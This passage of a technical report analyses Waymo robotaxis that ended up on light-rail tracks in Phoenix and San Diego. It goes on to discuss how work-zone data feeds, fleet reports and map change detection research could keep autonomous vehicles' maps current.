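Many reports suggested that the car was confused because the line was new, an idea that came from two local newsrooms and from Maynard. AZFamily, the news site of the Phoenix station KPHO, noted that the spot had undergone construction and gained light rail within the past year. KPNX (12 News) interviewed Maynard, who said that humans are good at working out how to get around a new situation and that Waymo's cars "don't have that capability". National and foreign outlets then repeated these remarks. Complex's *Waymo Passenger Jumps Out After Autonomous Car Stops*, for example, takes its description of "newly-built" tracks from 12 News.

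SlashGear went further and wrote that Waymo's systems "apparently" held older map data. It cited no map, log or statement from Waymo, and had just said the cause was hard to pinpoint without an official explanation. Waymo told CBS News only that safety was its top priority. None of these accounts includes a cause published by Waymo.

Boston 25 News says that the place "was under construction", but it is unclear whether crews were working there that morning or had built the railway there earlier. A recent map could easily lack a temporary change such as a row of cones on 7 January, whereas if construction had ended by June, there would have been seven months to correct the map.

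The incident's location is some evidence that the newness of the track mattered. The extension makes up 5.5 of the system's 35 miles, or about 16%. If the track's age had nothing to do with the incident, and Waymo's cars met every part of the system equally often, the chance of it happening on the extension would be about 16%. If new track was the cause, the chance would be close to 100%. By Bayes' rule, the location multiplies the odds that newness mattered by about six. The true factor could be higher or lower, because the reports don't include how often Waymo's cars drive beside each part of the system.

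Even with a perfect map of the extension, a car could handle the new track badly because its training data included few streets of that design. Maynard's remarks fit this explanation at least as well as they fit an outdated map, since he was talking about unfamiliar situations and not about maps.

If a map error caused the incident, it was more likely confined to one spot, or recent, than an error that had covered the whole line since it opened in June, seven months earlier. AZFamily said that Waymo updates its routes and systems weekly, which would allow about 30 updates between the opening and the incident. Waymo also says that its cars share road changes with the fleet. Suppose that ten Waymo trips a day used the corridor, and that an outdated map put a car on the track in 1% of them. That would produce about 21 such incidents over 214 days, but the press accounts describe one. The trip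 numbers are invented, but the argument holds for any reasonably busy street.

Light rail was not new to Waymo either, since the Phoenix area already had nearly 30 miles of it before the extension opened. Waymo's *Partnering with Valley Metro to explore public transportation solutions* (2018) announced plans to carry passengers to and from the area's buses and trains. This history doesn't show that Waymo's cars had much practice driving beside tracks, but it makes general unfamiliarity with light rail a weaker explanation than trouble with this particular junction.

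### Telling a stale map from other errors

A stale map could have put the car on the track. The buildings and outer kerbs along Central Avenue would match the map, so the car would locate itself correctly, but the map would show a traffic lane where the northbound track now lies. The planning software would follow the middle of that lane, and the car would enter the track at a junction, where the kerb has a gap. Past the junction, the kerbs beside the car would make it hard to leave. InsideEVs notes that the car did not drive over the kerb to get back to the road, so there was a kerb between the track and the traffic lanes where the bystander filmed the car.

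But a car with a correct map could end up in the same place. Its perception software might miss the kerb, or its localisation might place it one lane too far to the right, making it steer left to correct. The routing software might choose a left turn that the city has banned. The planning software might turn left too tightly and enter the track instead of the lane beyond it, or use the track to get around an obstacle. The bystander's video is consistent with all of these explanations.

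Waymo could tell them apart using the car's records and a replay, in which engineers rerun the recorded drive through the software with one part corrected.

| Explanation | What the records would show | What the replay would show |
|---|---|---|
| Stale map | A traffic lane on the car's map where the track is | The car stays off the track once engineers correct the map |
| Perception or localisation | A correct map, but a missed kerb or a wrong position for the car | The car stays off once engineers correct the detections or position |
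| Routing | A route that includes a banned turn or the track itself | The car stays off when given a legal route |
| Planning | A correct map, scene and route, but a path onto the track | Only a change to the planning software keeps the car off |

Some of these overlap. A routing error may come from a stale map that still lists the banned turn as allowed, so engineers would have to check the map entry behind the route before blaming the routing software. The replay also has to be a closed-loop test, because once the corrected car takes a different path, the old recording no longer matches what its cameras would see.

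There may also be no single cause. Suppose the map was wrong and the cameras missed the kerb, but either one working properly would have kept the car off the track. Correcting either fault would then prevent the incident in the replay, so an engineer who tried only one correction could blame that fault alone. It makes sense to try each correction separately and then fix both faults, because the next outdated map entry may be somewhere with no kerb for the cameras to detect.

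Why the car got onto the track and why it didn't leave promptly are also separate questions. The emergency lights suggest that the software or Waymo's staff had noticed a problem by the time the car moved forward, but not necessarily that the car had recognised a railway. If remote staff advised it to drive on or reverse, those movements reflect their advice. Establishing this would require records of every message between the car and the staff, with times.

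Outsiders could settle a few points without the car's data. The city's permits would show whether crews had closed a lane at Central and Southern that morning, and where. Footage from other cameras might show where the car entered the track. If several Waymo cars made the same mistake there, that would suggest a cause they shared, such as the map, the route or the software version, whereas a single failure where other cars passed safely would suggest a cause specific to that trip.

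A regulator can also ask for the cause directly. After a power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in traffic lanes and junctions. California's Public Utilities Commission asked the company in writing how many stoppages there were, how long they lasted and what caused them, and Waymo (2026) filed responses. The press reports on Phoenix mention no such exchange.

### A stopped car on an old line in San Diego

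In November 2026 another driverless Waymo car stopped on railway tracks, at a crossing beside the County Center/Little Italy station in San Diego. The city's light rail, known as the trolley, has been running since 1981. Waymo launched its public service there only on 1 September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I feel safer around a Waymo.'* (2026). KPBS's *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (2026) reports that tests with human drivers began in 2025.

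The gates came down while the car was between them, and it reversed through the gate behind it. AI Incident Database's *Light-rail systems* reports that the car bent the gate and forced a waiting driver to back up, and that a witness said the trolley operator braked before the crossing. San Diego's Metropolitan Transit System (MTS) opened an investigation. Waymo did not answer questions about the incident from the public broadcaster KPBS.

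Sources give different dates for the incident. KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* cites the transit agency's account, which dates it to Monday, 16 November. Asianet Newsable's *Driverless Robotaxi Smashes Through Railroad Barrier* gives Tuesday, 17 November. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* also gives the 17th, but it cites Asianet Newsable and notes that people were sharing the footage that day. Monday is better supported because the date comes from the agency that runs the trolley.

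The reports also disagree about whether anyone was in the car. SicurAUTO.it's *Waymo impazzisce al passaggio a livello*, an Italian report based on the video, says that nobody was aboard. The Bosnian site Mondo, in *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, relays a local television report in which a station guard, the only source for this claim, said that two passengers got out when they saw the gates falling. Both accounts could be true if the video begins after the passengers had left, and SicurAUTO.it describes the car as already stuck when the footage starts.

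New track can't explain this incident because the crossing has been there for decades, which also makes an outdated map less likely than in Phoenix. Distribution shift is still possible, since temporary work nearby could have made the map wrong and the crossing may have been underrepresented in Waymo's training data. The incident shows that a Waymo car can end up stopped on rails even when the line isn't new.

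Asianet Newsable mentions local reports of a wrong turn and describes heavy traffic around the station. SicurAUTO.it infers that the car entered the crossing without being sure that it could clear it. Neither explanation comes from the transit agency's investigation. The second would be an error of prediction or planning, which could happen even with a perfect map. If a 16 ft car follows a queue across a 40 ft crossing at 5 mph, it has to travel 56 ft before its rear is clear, which takes 7.6 seconds. If the queue stops after four seconds, the car has gone only 29 ft and is standing on the tracks. To avoid this, the car has to wait before the crossing until the free space on the far side is at least as long as the car.

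Once the gates were down, reversing through one may well have been the right decision. Rail-safety advice for trapped drivers is generally to break through a gate, because a collision with a train is far worse than a damaged gate. Software that always treated a lowered gate as a solid obstacle would have kept the car on the tracks.

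## Learning of a change before the car arrives

Road closures are usually planned in advance, so a robotaxi company can often learn of one before its cars get there. Plans give the most notice but are often wrong in the details. A passing car can measure the site closely, but only once work has begun.

### Where the information comes from

Contractors generally need permission to close a lane. The system run by Caltrans, California's transport department, receives about 50,000 closure requests a month, according to the Institute of Transportation Engineers' *Connected Work Zone Verification and Validation Survey Results* (2025). Florida's contractors submit their plans to a similar system and also use it to report when they close and reopen a lane. These later reports matter because a permit shows only when a crew may work. In an example from the National Academies' *Data Integration, Sharing,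 and Management for Transportation Planning and Traffic Operations* (2025), a plan lists a 10-mile work zone from 11 pm to 6 am for three weeks, but on one day the crew works along only 3 miles and finishes at 6:30.

For a new rail line, the transit agency announces lane closures, test trains and the opening date, usually in notices written for the public. Someone at the robotaxi company then has to match a phrase such as "one lane each way south of the station" to specific lanes on the map.

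A company's own cars can also report what they pass. Wullrich, Steinke and Goehring (2026) tested this in *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving*, using recordings from a research car that had driven past eleven roadwork sites in Berlin. Their software combined camera and lidar data and located the edges of the roadworks with an average error of 0.32 m, less than a tenth of a freeway lane's width. The software could miss the far end of a site when other objects hid it, and the car's lidar detected traffic cones only at very short range.

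Finally, a company or road agency can send a vehicle to record the site. *Are Work Zones and Connected Automated Vehicles Ready for a Harmonious Coexistence?* (2021) describes a method in which staff drive in the open lane nearest the work with an accurate GPS receiver and mark where the work zone and the workers' area begin and end. *Concept of Operations for the Safe Integration of Automated Vehicles* (Kopko and Rhone, 2021) includes a mapping van in its plan for Pennsylvania's trials. Caltrans developed a tool for correcting a work zone's mapped shape by hand or from video.

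### The Work Zone Data Exchange format

Road agencies used to store closure data in different ways, which made the data expensive for car makers and navigation companies to use. According to U.S. DOT's *Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx)*, the department launched a common format to solve this. An agency publishes a feed, which is a file that companies' software downloads repeatedly. Each closure in the feed is a "road event", made up of a line on the map and a set of fields.

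Suppose a crew plans to close the right-hand lane of a three-lane northbound freeway in Phoenix from 23:00 on 4 November to 05:00 the next morning. The crew starts at 22:00 instead, and the contractor tells the road agency at 22:20. The table shows the main fields of the agency's corrected entry.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| geometry | A line 3 miles long | The stretch of road affected |
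| direction | northbound | The side of the freeway affected |
| start_date | 5 November, 05:00 UTC | 22:00 on 4 November in Phoenix |
| end_date | 5 November, 12:00 UTC | 05:00 on 5 November in Phoenix |
| is_start_date_verified | true | A person or device has confirmed that work began |
| is_end_date_verified | false | The end time is still only a plan |
| is_start_position_verified, is_end_position_verified | false, false | No GPS device has measured either end |
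| location_method | junction-method | The agency placed the ends by reference to junctions |
| vehicle_impact | some-lanes-closed | Traffic can still pass |
| lanes | 1 open, 2 open, 3 closed | Lanes numbered from the left |
| reduced_speed_limit_kph | 88.5 | A temporary limit of 55 mph |
| work_zone_type | static | The work zone is not a moving convoy |

OHGO's *Work Zone Documentation*, from Ohio's traveller information service, specifies that times are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is seven hours ahead of Phoenix. Software that mistook the 05:00 UTC start for local time would close the lane on its map seven hours late, just as the crew planned to reopen it.

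The "verified" fields and the location method help a company decide how far to trust an entry. Rekor's *Schema Structure*, a software vendor's guide to the format, lists location methods based on channelising devices, signs or junctions. An entry based on junctions may be good enough for choosing a route but can put the start of the closure far from the first cone.

If an agency lists any lanes, it must list all of them, according to *Creating a WZDx Feed*. It must also split a closure into separate events wherever a lane's status changes. If the crew on the sample freeway also closed the middle lane for the last mile, the agency would need two linked events.

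Some information doesn't fit the format well. Colorado's transport department told ITE that an event can't include a schedule of expected activity, so a closure that recurs every night for three weeks may need 21 events. The department also sometimes knows only where a closure starts and ends, and a straight line between the two points may not follow the road.

### How many agencies publish feeds, and how accurate they are

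The federal registry held 40 active feeds in June 2026, according to the U.S. DOT Volpe Center's *Enhanced Work Zone Data Exchange Program Improves Roadway Safety* (2026). The number of agencies providing them is harder to establish. U.S. DOT lists 25 jurisdictions, mostly states, and the Volpe Center names four more states whose feeds joined the registry or changed in the past year: Idaho, Illinois, Indiana and Oregon. That makes at least 29 if none has since withdrawn.

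The list includes Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix. The county collects closure data from other agencies in the region, according to MCDOT's *Maricopa County Regional Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx) v1.1 Feed Sample*. Some cities publish data on their own roadworks, as Austin does in the *Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx) JSON Feed* (2024). Colorado, Massachusetts and Illinois have also begun to publish in Connected Work Zones, a successor format that became a formal standard in 2025.

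A valid feed can still contain wrong information, even about work zones labelled "verified". *Guidance for Incorporating Work Zone Data within Traffic Management Operations* (Iowa State University's Institute for Transportation, 2024) compared feeds with connected arrow boards, which transmit their position and whether they are on. In Iowa, the boards for "verified" work zones came on an average of 290 minutes before the reported start time and 0.99 miles before the reported location. For work zones labelled "estimated", the differences were smaller, at 139 minutes and 0.51 miles.

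Part of the 0.99-mile difference may not be an error, because an arrow board stands where the taper begins, while an agency may report where the work itself begins. At 65 mph, the 780 ft taper and 645 ft buffer described earlier put these points 0.27 miles apart, only about a quarter of the difference. The time difference averages nearly five hours, which is longer than it takes to set out cones, although a few extreme cases could have raised the average.

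Agencies may also fail to report some work zones. Only 31.1% of arrow board activations in Iowa, 11.3% in Wisconsin and 1.2% in Colorado were near a reported work zone, though the researchers used an experimental feed for Colorado. Not all of the other activations were unreported closures. Across 18 states, 38% of activations were more than 50 ft from the nearest road in the data, so some boards were probably in depots or on roads that the data didn't include.

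Berlin's official roadworks map, which is separate from WZDx, had similar problems. It listed nine of the eleven sites that Wullrich and colleagues measured, but none of the nine entries matched the site. Some were half a block off, and others didn't show that a whole lane was closed. One site appeared on the map in late April 2025, about five months after the research car recorded it. Differences in timing can't explain all the errors, because the researchers checked at least four sites while the entries were current. Eleven sites are too few to give an error rate for the city, but enough to show that a company shouldn't copy official entries into an HD map without checking them.

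### From the first report to the car's route

On the sample freeway, the robotaxi company has to verify the agency's new report, edit its map, send the edit to the fleet and change the cars' routes. The update reaches the cars at 22:45.

Most of the delay before publication probably comes from people reporting and entering changes. Caltrans told ITE that its data feeds update within one or two minutes of a change to the closure information. But someone first has to enter the change, and Caltrans lists timely updates and staff training among its difficulties. Colorado relies largely on contractors to tell traffic centre operators what they are doing. Iowa State University's Institute for Transportation blames manual entry for another common error, traveller information websites showing a work zone as active when nobody is working there.

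To verify the report, the company could look for an arrow board signal, a traffic camera image or a report from one of its cars. An arrow board may be hard to match to the right closure. Colorado has to infer the match from the device's location, time and other properties. In the Iowa State data, 13.4% of board locations couldn't be tied to a single road even when the researchers searched only within 25 ft. A board on an exit ramp could therefore appear to confirm a closure on the freeway beside it.

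Verification also takes time, and cars keep arriving meanwhile. One solution is to require less evidence for responses that are easy to reverse. The company could route cars away from the freeway after one plausible report, but wait for confirmation before changing which lanes its map shows as open.

The map editor can then close the wrong lane. Lane 3 is the right-hand lane of the sample freeway, but if an exit lane begins halfway along, lane 4 becomes the right-hand lane. An editor who applied "right lane closed" to the whole stretch would close the exit lane and leave lane 3 open where the cones are. A similar mistake can happen if the company's map numbers lanes from the right and the feed numbers them from the left.

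The edit still has to reach every car. Companies that use a feed generally have to keep downloading it to check for changes, and Colorado has asked for a way to push changes out instead. Checking every five minutes adds two and a half minutes to the delay on average. Cars without a mobile signal get the update even later. A car that has already passed the last exit before the closure can't take another route, but the update can still prompt it to change lanes early.

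The company also has to remove the closure from its map when the work ends. If the map reopens the lane automatically at 05:00 and the crew works until 05:30, cars will treat a closed lane as open for half an hour. If the closure has no expiry time, it can stay on the map for months. Reports from passing cars would show whether the lane had reopened, but the closure on the map may be keeping every car away. The company can instead mark the lane as uncertain at the planned end time and send a car with a human driver to check it.

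### Counting the cars exposed

Suppose that 1,200 vehicles an hour travel north on the sample freeway and that 1% of them, or 12 an hour, are the company's robotaxis. If the delay between the closure and the update is D minutes, the expected number of robotaxis that arrive without notice is

N = 12 · D / 60.

The crew closes the lane at 22:00 and the update reaches the fleet at 22:45, so D is 45 minutes and N is 9 cars. Four of the cars arrive before anyone reports the closure, and the other five arrive while the agency and the company process the report. If a third of the nine are in the right-hand lane, three have to merge without advance notice. Without the update, the cars would have relied on the planned start of 23:00, and N would have been 12.

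A connected arrow board that reported the closure immediately would reduce N, the expected number of cars exposed, from 9 to 5, even if processing still took 25 minutes. Reports from the fleet could reduce N further. The first robotaxi arrives about five minutes after the closure on average, and if its report reached the other cars five minutes later, N would be about 2. N would fall below 1 only if the whole process took less than five minutes.

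The company could also allow for early starts by treating every planned closure as active an hour early. That would have protected all the cars in this example, but it would cause about 12 unnecessary detours on each night when the crew starts on time. An hour is also much less than the average difference in Iowa.

### Avoiding the area, slowing down or mapping it

Once the company knows about the closure, it can route its cars around the site, slow them down or send a mapping car. About 75 robotaxis would pass the site between 22:45 and 05:00. If a detour adds six minutes to each trip, they would drive about seven and a half extra hours in total.

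Rerouting can work even when the reported location is approximate. If the company avoids the whole stretch between two exits, it doesn't need to know where in that stretch the cones begin. But if the report places the closure beyond the wrong exit, or puts a city closure half a block away from its actual location, the detour may lead straight to the roadworks. The detour may also have roadworks of its own. Waymo's operational changes after its 2026 recalls also concern planned freeway closures.

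Driving the 3 miles at 55 mph instead of 65 mph adds only about 30 seconds per trip, or 38 minutes for all 75 cars. Braking distance is proportional to the square of speed, so it falls by about 28%. The car also has more time to recognise the cones, but it still has to work out which lane is closed. Lowering the speed therefore makes most sense for cars that can't avoid the closure, or whose company trusts the software to handle the layout.

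A mapping car can supply the exact layout, but it takes time to get there. If it passed the site at 23:30 and the company released the new map an hour later, the map would be useful for four and a half hours. That may not justify the trip for one night's work, and the crew might move the cones in the meantime. For a construction stage that lasts six weeks, the same trip is a small effort compared with weeks of detours. The company could reroute cars at first, then let them return once it has mapped and checked the site.

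### Messages to drivers who use driver assistance

Equipment near a work zone can also send messages directly to cars. The Federal Highway Administration's *Work Zone Management for Light Vehicles Using Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA)* (2025) describes this as a way to inform automated vehicles of the work zone before they arrive, since some may be using older maps. In a car with driver assistance, the message can prompt the driver to take over.

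The Federal Highway Administration's *Effects of Work Zone Infrastructure on Transitioning From Automated to Manual Driving* (2024) tested a message on an in-car screen with 88 drivers on a closed runway in Texas. The drivers approached a lane closure at about 50 mph in a car with adaptive cruise control and lane centring. Each driver made one pass with the message and one without, and the researchers varied the order.

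The four kinds of message differed in detail and timing. A basic message announced a work zone ahead, and a detailed one added the distance and the direction in which to merge. Each appeared either 312 ft or 1,640 ft before the first warning sign, about 25 or 43 seconds before the closure.

Drivers switched off the assistance an average of 1,230 ft before the closure when they received a message, compared with 803 ft when they didn't. That gave them about six more seconds at their speed. They also moved into the open lane an average of 440 ft earlier with a message. Drivers who received the early, detailed message took over and changed lanes soonest.

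Earlier notice alone did not make drivers take over earlier. Drivers who got the late messages switched off the assistance about 8 seconds afterwards, 17 seconds before the closure. Those who got the early messages waited about 27 seconds and switched it off 16 seconds before the closure. The detail in the message seems to have mattered more, perhaps because an instruction to merge gives the driver something to do at once.

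The messages drew some attention away from the road. Drivers looked at the screen for 1.05 seconds on average when it showed a message and 0.33 seconds when it didn't, and they spent 0.66 seconds less looking at the warning signs. Heart rate and skin response, the two measures of stress, did not differ significantly.

The benefit could be smaller on a real freeway. The researchers left out the arrow board because drivers can see one from more than a mile away and might have ignored the screen. They also told participants to watch for messages and to take control in the work zone, which drivers on an ordinary trip may not do.

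Every message in the experiment was also correct and appeared in the right place, which may not be true of messages based on a public feed. The early message appeared about 3,140 ft before the closure. If a feed placed the closure 0.99 miles too far along the road, the average difference in Iowa, the driver would see that message about 2,100 ft after passing the arrow board.

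## Noticing on the road that the map is wrong

Advance notice doesn't reach every car in time. On the sample freeway, four robotaxis arrived before anyone had reported the closure. Their map showed the lane as open, but their sensors detected cones. Map change detection compares the map with sensor data to check whether the map is still right. *Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) introduced the first public dataset of real map changes for testing this.

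### From the stored map to an alarm

Suppose a city has repainted a three-lane street with two lanes, and a car with the old map drives along it. The map stores each lane line as a row of points with fixed coordinates. The software first calculates where each point ought to appear in the front camera's image. If X is the point's position on the map, R and t convert it into a position relative to the camera, and K describes the lens, then the point's place in the image is

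u ∝ K · (R · X + t).

R and t come from localisation, so an error in the car's heading shifts the whole drawing. At 30 m ahead, a 1-degree error moves a line about half a metre sideways, several times the width of the paint. Lambert and Hays assume the car's position and heading are accurate.

The software also has to ignore map elements that are hidden from the camera. A crosswalk behind a parked lorry and one that a crew has removed are both missing from the image, but only the removed one is a change to the road. Lambert and Hays use lidar to measure the distance to the nearest surface in each direction, and drop any map element that lies behind that surface.

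The result is a drawing of the old three-lane street from the camera's viewpoint, which a neural network compares with the photograph. Lambert and Hays got much better results when they stacked the two as layers of a single input image than when two branches of the network processed them separately and merged their outputs at the end. The two-branch version did no better than guessing. Lambert and Hays suggest that separate branches lose the fine detail needed to line up the map with the road.

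The network produces a mismatch score for each view. One view is weak evidence, so the company can combine scores from several views and several cars. For each score, it needs the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that score is on a changed road than on an unchanged one. The odds that the road has changed are then

odds after n views = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ.

A low score has a ratio below 1, so a car that passes without detecting a change lowers the odds that the map is wrong. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the errors in the different views are independent.

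The last step is to decide how to respond when the road may have changed. If missing a real change does 100 times as much harm as slowing down unnecessarily, the car should slow down whenever the probability of a change is above about 1%. Deleting a lane from the whole fleet's map requires much stronger evidence, because a mistake in that map affects every car.

### The first test on real changes

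Lambert and Hays, then at the self-driving company Argo AI, searched thousands of hours of fleet recordings for places where the road no longer matched the map. Their dataset has 1,043 recordings, averaging 54 seconds each, from six American cities. More than 200 of the recordings contain a real change.

There were too few real changes for training, so the researchers kept them for validation and testing and made training examples by editing correct maps. Deleting a crosswalk from a map is much easier than removing one convincingly from a photograph. They used six kinds of edit, including deleting a lane line, changing its colour and adding a bike lane.

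The table shows the average of the percentage of changed views and the percentage of unchanged views that the network got right. Guessing would score 50%. The "labels" come from a separate network that marks which pixels are road, lane line or crosswalk.

| What the network received | Edited maps | Real changes |
|---|---|---|
| Map only, drawn from the front camera's viewpoint | 84% | 54% |
| Camera image and map | 86% | 68% |
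| Camera image, labels and map | 84% | 72% |
| Images, labels and map, all drawn from above | 91% | 67% |

The network in the first row had no view of the road, yet it scored 84% on edited maps because it had learned to recognise signs of tampering in the maps, such as a lopsided arrangement of crosswalks. On real changes it did little better than guessing. A high score on artificial changes is therefore poor evidence that a detector will work on a real street.

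The network in the third row got 67% of changed views and 78% of unchanged ones right. Lambert and Hays trained another version with some of its inputs randomly blanked out, which raised the average to 73%. They concluded that such a model was still far from accurate enough to use in a car.

They also left out temporary changes, which they said are far more common in cities than permanent ones. They thought object-detection software should handle cones and barriers. Their results therefore apply more directly to a repainted street or a finished rail line than to an overnight lane closure.

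### Building a new map and correcting an old one

A car that detects an error in its map still needs the correct layout to drive by. *SceneEdited* (2025), a test dataset for updating 3D city maps, describes the output of change detectors as noisy, coarse and often too imprecise for repairing a map. Many newer methods therefore produce map elements directly.

In online map building, a network turns the current camera images into a small map of the lane lines, road edges and crosswalks around the car. *Driver2Map* (2026) also gives the network a navigation map, which shows how roads connect, and a satellite image, which adds detail. Another module fills in parts of the road that vehicles or pedestrians hide. These additions help on ordinary streets, but the navigation map and satellite image may predate the roadworks.

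Other methods start from the stored map and correct it. *RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that, as the car drives, sorts map elements into those that still match the road, those that are outdated and those that are new. The system also estimates how precisely it has located each point, and a cloud service uses these estimates to merge the results of many drives.

Removing the outdated elements also helps the car work out its own position. The average sideways error fell from 16.3 cm to 12.5 cm when the software stopped trying to match them to the road. Merging several drives made the map more accurate. On straight roads, it scored 45.6 out of 100 after a second drive and 57.6 after a third, compared with 39.9 for the best existing method, but Du and colleagues had only 15 suitable clips for this test.

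Du and colleagues' results for change detection are much weaker. On added and removed crosswalks in Lambert and Hays's data, their system correctly classified 48.9% of changed cases and 66.0% of unchanged ones. That averages about 57%, compared with 54% for the original method. The system missed just over half of the changes, although Du and colleagues describe it as particularly sensitive to them.

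Merging recordings from different drives can also remove temporary changes from the map. In *RoadMap* (2021), a redrawn lane line gradually replaced the old one on a shared map as the software merged more recordings. Du and colleagues say their system gradually removes temporary observations by voting. This removes errors caused by a passing lorry, but it could also remove a lane closure that lasts one night.

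The best evidence on how well networks correct a stored map comes from Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt (2025), in *ArgoTweak*. They edited the maps for Lambert and Hays's recordings by hand to create realistic outdated versions for training. For testing, they used real outdated maps and drew the correct current ones. Their network scored 39.4 out of 100 for map accuracy without a stored map and 77.7 with an outdated one.

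Most of that score comes from parts of the road that haven't changed, so it is weaker evidence for keeping an old map than it seems. When Wild and colleagues scored changed and unchanged elements separately, one version of the network got 79.0 on the unchanged elements and only 14.7 on the changed ones. It told changed scenes from unchanged ones with 66.5% accuracy. A second version raised this accuracy to 70.5%, but its score for drawing the changed elements fell to 10.4. Both versions were much worse at drawing the new layout than at noticing a change.

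Part of the difficulty is that these networks usually train on artificial map changes. Bateman, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined how well such training carries over to real changes in *Exploring Real World Map Change Generalization of Prior-Informed HD Map Prediction Models*, which Wild and colleagues cite as finding that the networks struggle with them. Immel, Fehler and colleagues (2024) argue in *M3TR* that most artificial changes don't fit the sensor data logically, which helps explain why networks trained on them do worse on real roads. In Wild and colleagues' comparison, a network trained on maps edited by a script was 36.0 points less accurate at detecting real changes than artificial ones, but with hand-edited maps the gap was only 3.5 points. In *Uni-PrevPredMap*, Peng (2025) trains a network both with and without a stored map so that it can't simply learn to copy the map.

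Map companies already use automatic updating on a large scale. Ning, Li and Zhao (2026) report in *PGU-Decoder* that their system at Amap, Alibaba's map service, cut the time between updates from a week to an hour and the cost of manual checking by 95%. They also report quality scores above 98% on three tasks, including finding where lanes merge and split. These are the company's own figures, and they are for updating a central map, which is easier than having a single car correct its map as it drives.

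More frequent map updates would greatly reduce, but not eliminate, the number of cars that have to detect a changed road themselves. If 12 robotaxis an hour pass the road and the change goes into the next scheduled update, an average of about 1,000 cars pass before a weekly update and 6 before an hourly one.

### Why most alarms are false

When changes are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 0.1% of road stretches have changed since the map was made, and that a detector raises an alarm on 90% of changed stretches and 1% of unchanged ones. Out of a million stretches, 1,000 have changed, and the detector flags 900 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 unchanged ones. The probability that an alarm is real is therefore

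900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%.

Now suppose that a second car passes each flagged stretch and that its errors are independent of the first car's. It flags 810 of the 900 changed stretches again, but only about 100 of the 9,990 unchanged ones. The probability after two alarms is

810 / (810 + 100) ≈ 89%.

A third independent alarm would raise it to 99.9%. But waiting for more alarms means missing more changes. If each stretch of road gets two passes and the company acts only when both cars raise an alarm, it finds 81% of changes instead of 90%.

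By the earlier rule, an 8% chance of a change is enough reason to slow down. But if each stretch is 30 m long, a 1% false-alarm rate means a false alarm about every two miles. Passengers and drivers behind the car would soon notice it slowing down that often.

Permanent changes are much rarer than 0.1%. Lambert and Hays divided cities into 30 m squares and estimated that about one in every 18,124 squares a car enters has a changed lane layout or crosswalk. At that rate, only about 0.5% of the example detector's alarms would be real. A detector as accurate as the network in the third row of the table would raise about 12 false alarms per mile, and about one alarm in 6,000 would be real. These last two figures are rough because the network classified views, not squares. A stricter threshold would give fewer false alarms but miss more changes.

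The rate also varies by place. Among squares that the fleet had visited at least five times, 0.68% changed within five months in Pittsburgh but only 0.07% in Palo Alto. The same alarm is therefore more likely to indicate a real change in Pittsburgh than in Palo Alto.

Advance notice can raise the starting probability much further. If a road agency's feed lists a closure and its listings are right half the time, a single alarm from the example detector raises the probability from 50% to 99%. An unreliable feed and an unreliable detector can be useful together if they make different mistakes.

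### Two alarms from the same model

The 89% figure assumes that the two cars' false alarms are independent, which is unlikely if both cars run the same network. Lambert and Hays list season, lighting, faded markings and hidden objects as things that alter an image without changing the road's layout. If faded paint at one junction triggers a false alarm in the first car, the second car will probably raise the same alarm, because the same network is processing almost the same image.

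The table shows how quickly the second alarm becomes weaker evidence as false alarms become more likely to repeat. The other numbers stay the same.

| Chance that a false alarm repeats | Probability of a real change after two alarms |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 89% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 90% | 8% |

In the last row, the second alarm adds nothing because it is as likely on an unchanged stretch as on a changed one. Consecutive images from one car are probably closest to this case, so a hundred alarms from a car waiting at a red light may provide little more evidence than a single alarm.

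To get more independent evidence, the company can compare passes made at different times of day, from different lanes or with a different sensor. A second network trained on other data would also help, as would a person looking at the images. None of these checks is fully independent, because the same problem can affect them all. Faded paint, for example, can mislead the system both at noon and at night.

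Several cars can miss the same change to the road. If a detector misses 10% of changes and its errors are independent from car to car, three cars will all miss a given change only once in 1,000 times. But if the missed changes are all of one kind, such as new medians, every car can miss the same one. The company might then take a hundred uneventful trips as proof that the map is right.

### Should the car carry a detailed map?

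Since outdated maps are hard to detect, some developers want cars to depend less on maps. A map-light car uses a simple map, or none, and works out the lane layout from its sensors, so it has no detailed stored layout to mislead it when a crew moves a lane. Lambert and Hays warn that a car that treats its map as certain can make confident but wrong assumptions. Detailed maps are also expensive to label and maintain, and Nuro's *Exploring HD mapping that scales* attributes much of the interest in online map building to that work.

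Kodiak's *Navigating construction* argues that a self-driving truck on a highway has to get through roadworks, while a robotaxi stuck at them is fairly easy to rescue. Kodiak says its trucks can follow lane markings when they detect a new construction zone, then update their map and share it with the fleet. Because the maps are relatively low in resolution, the company can send the updates wirelessly.

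These are Kodiak's claims about its own design, and it gives no figures for how often the method works. Its example drive doesn't test the claims, because the truck already had an updated map that included the construction zone. Kodiak says that with that map, the drive was much like any other.

A car that relies little on a stored map also gives up information that its sensors can't easily replace, because their range is limited. *NavMapFusion* (2025) notes that even a coarse map can fill gaps where the road is distant or hidden. Du and colleagues' system maps the road up to 36 m ahead, a distance that a car at 65 mph covers in 1.2 seconds. Even at 25 mph, a car needs more room than that to stop, since FHWA lists a stopping distance of 155 ft (47 m). Commercial systems may reach further, but Bateman and colleagues wrote in 2024 that building maps while driving was still a significant challenge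 at the quality needed for safe driverless use.

Some facts about a lane are hard to recognise even at close range. A reserved rail track in the middle of a street looks much like another lane because it has edges and runs parallel to the traffic lanes. Wild and colleagues wrote that they left lane type out of their network because no current map-building network detected bus or bike lanes separately. Such a network could outline a track as a lane but couldn't label it as reserved for trains. A correct map entry would give the car that information before it reached the junction.

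Du and colleagues associate driving without a stored map with basic functions such as lane centring and emergency braking. They expect driverless cars in dense cities to need shared maps, including for left turns across oncoming traffic. Their system builds shared maps, so they aren't neutral, but the limits on range and lane type support their view.

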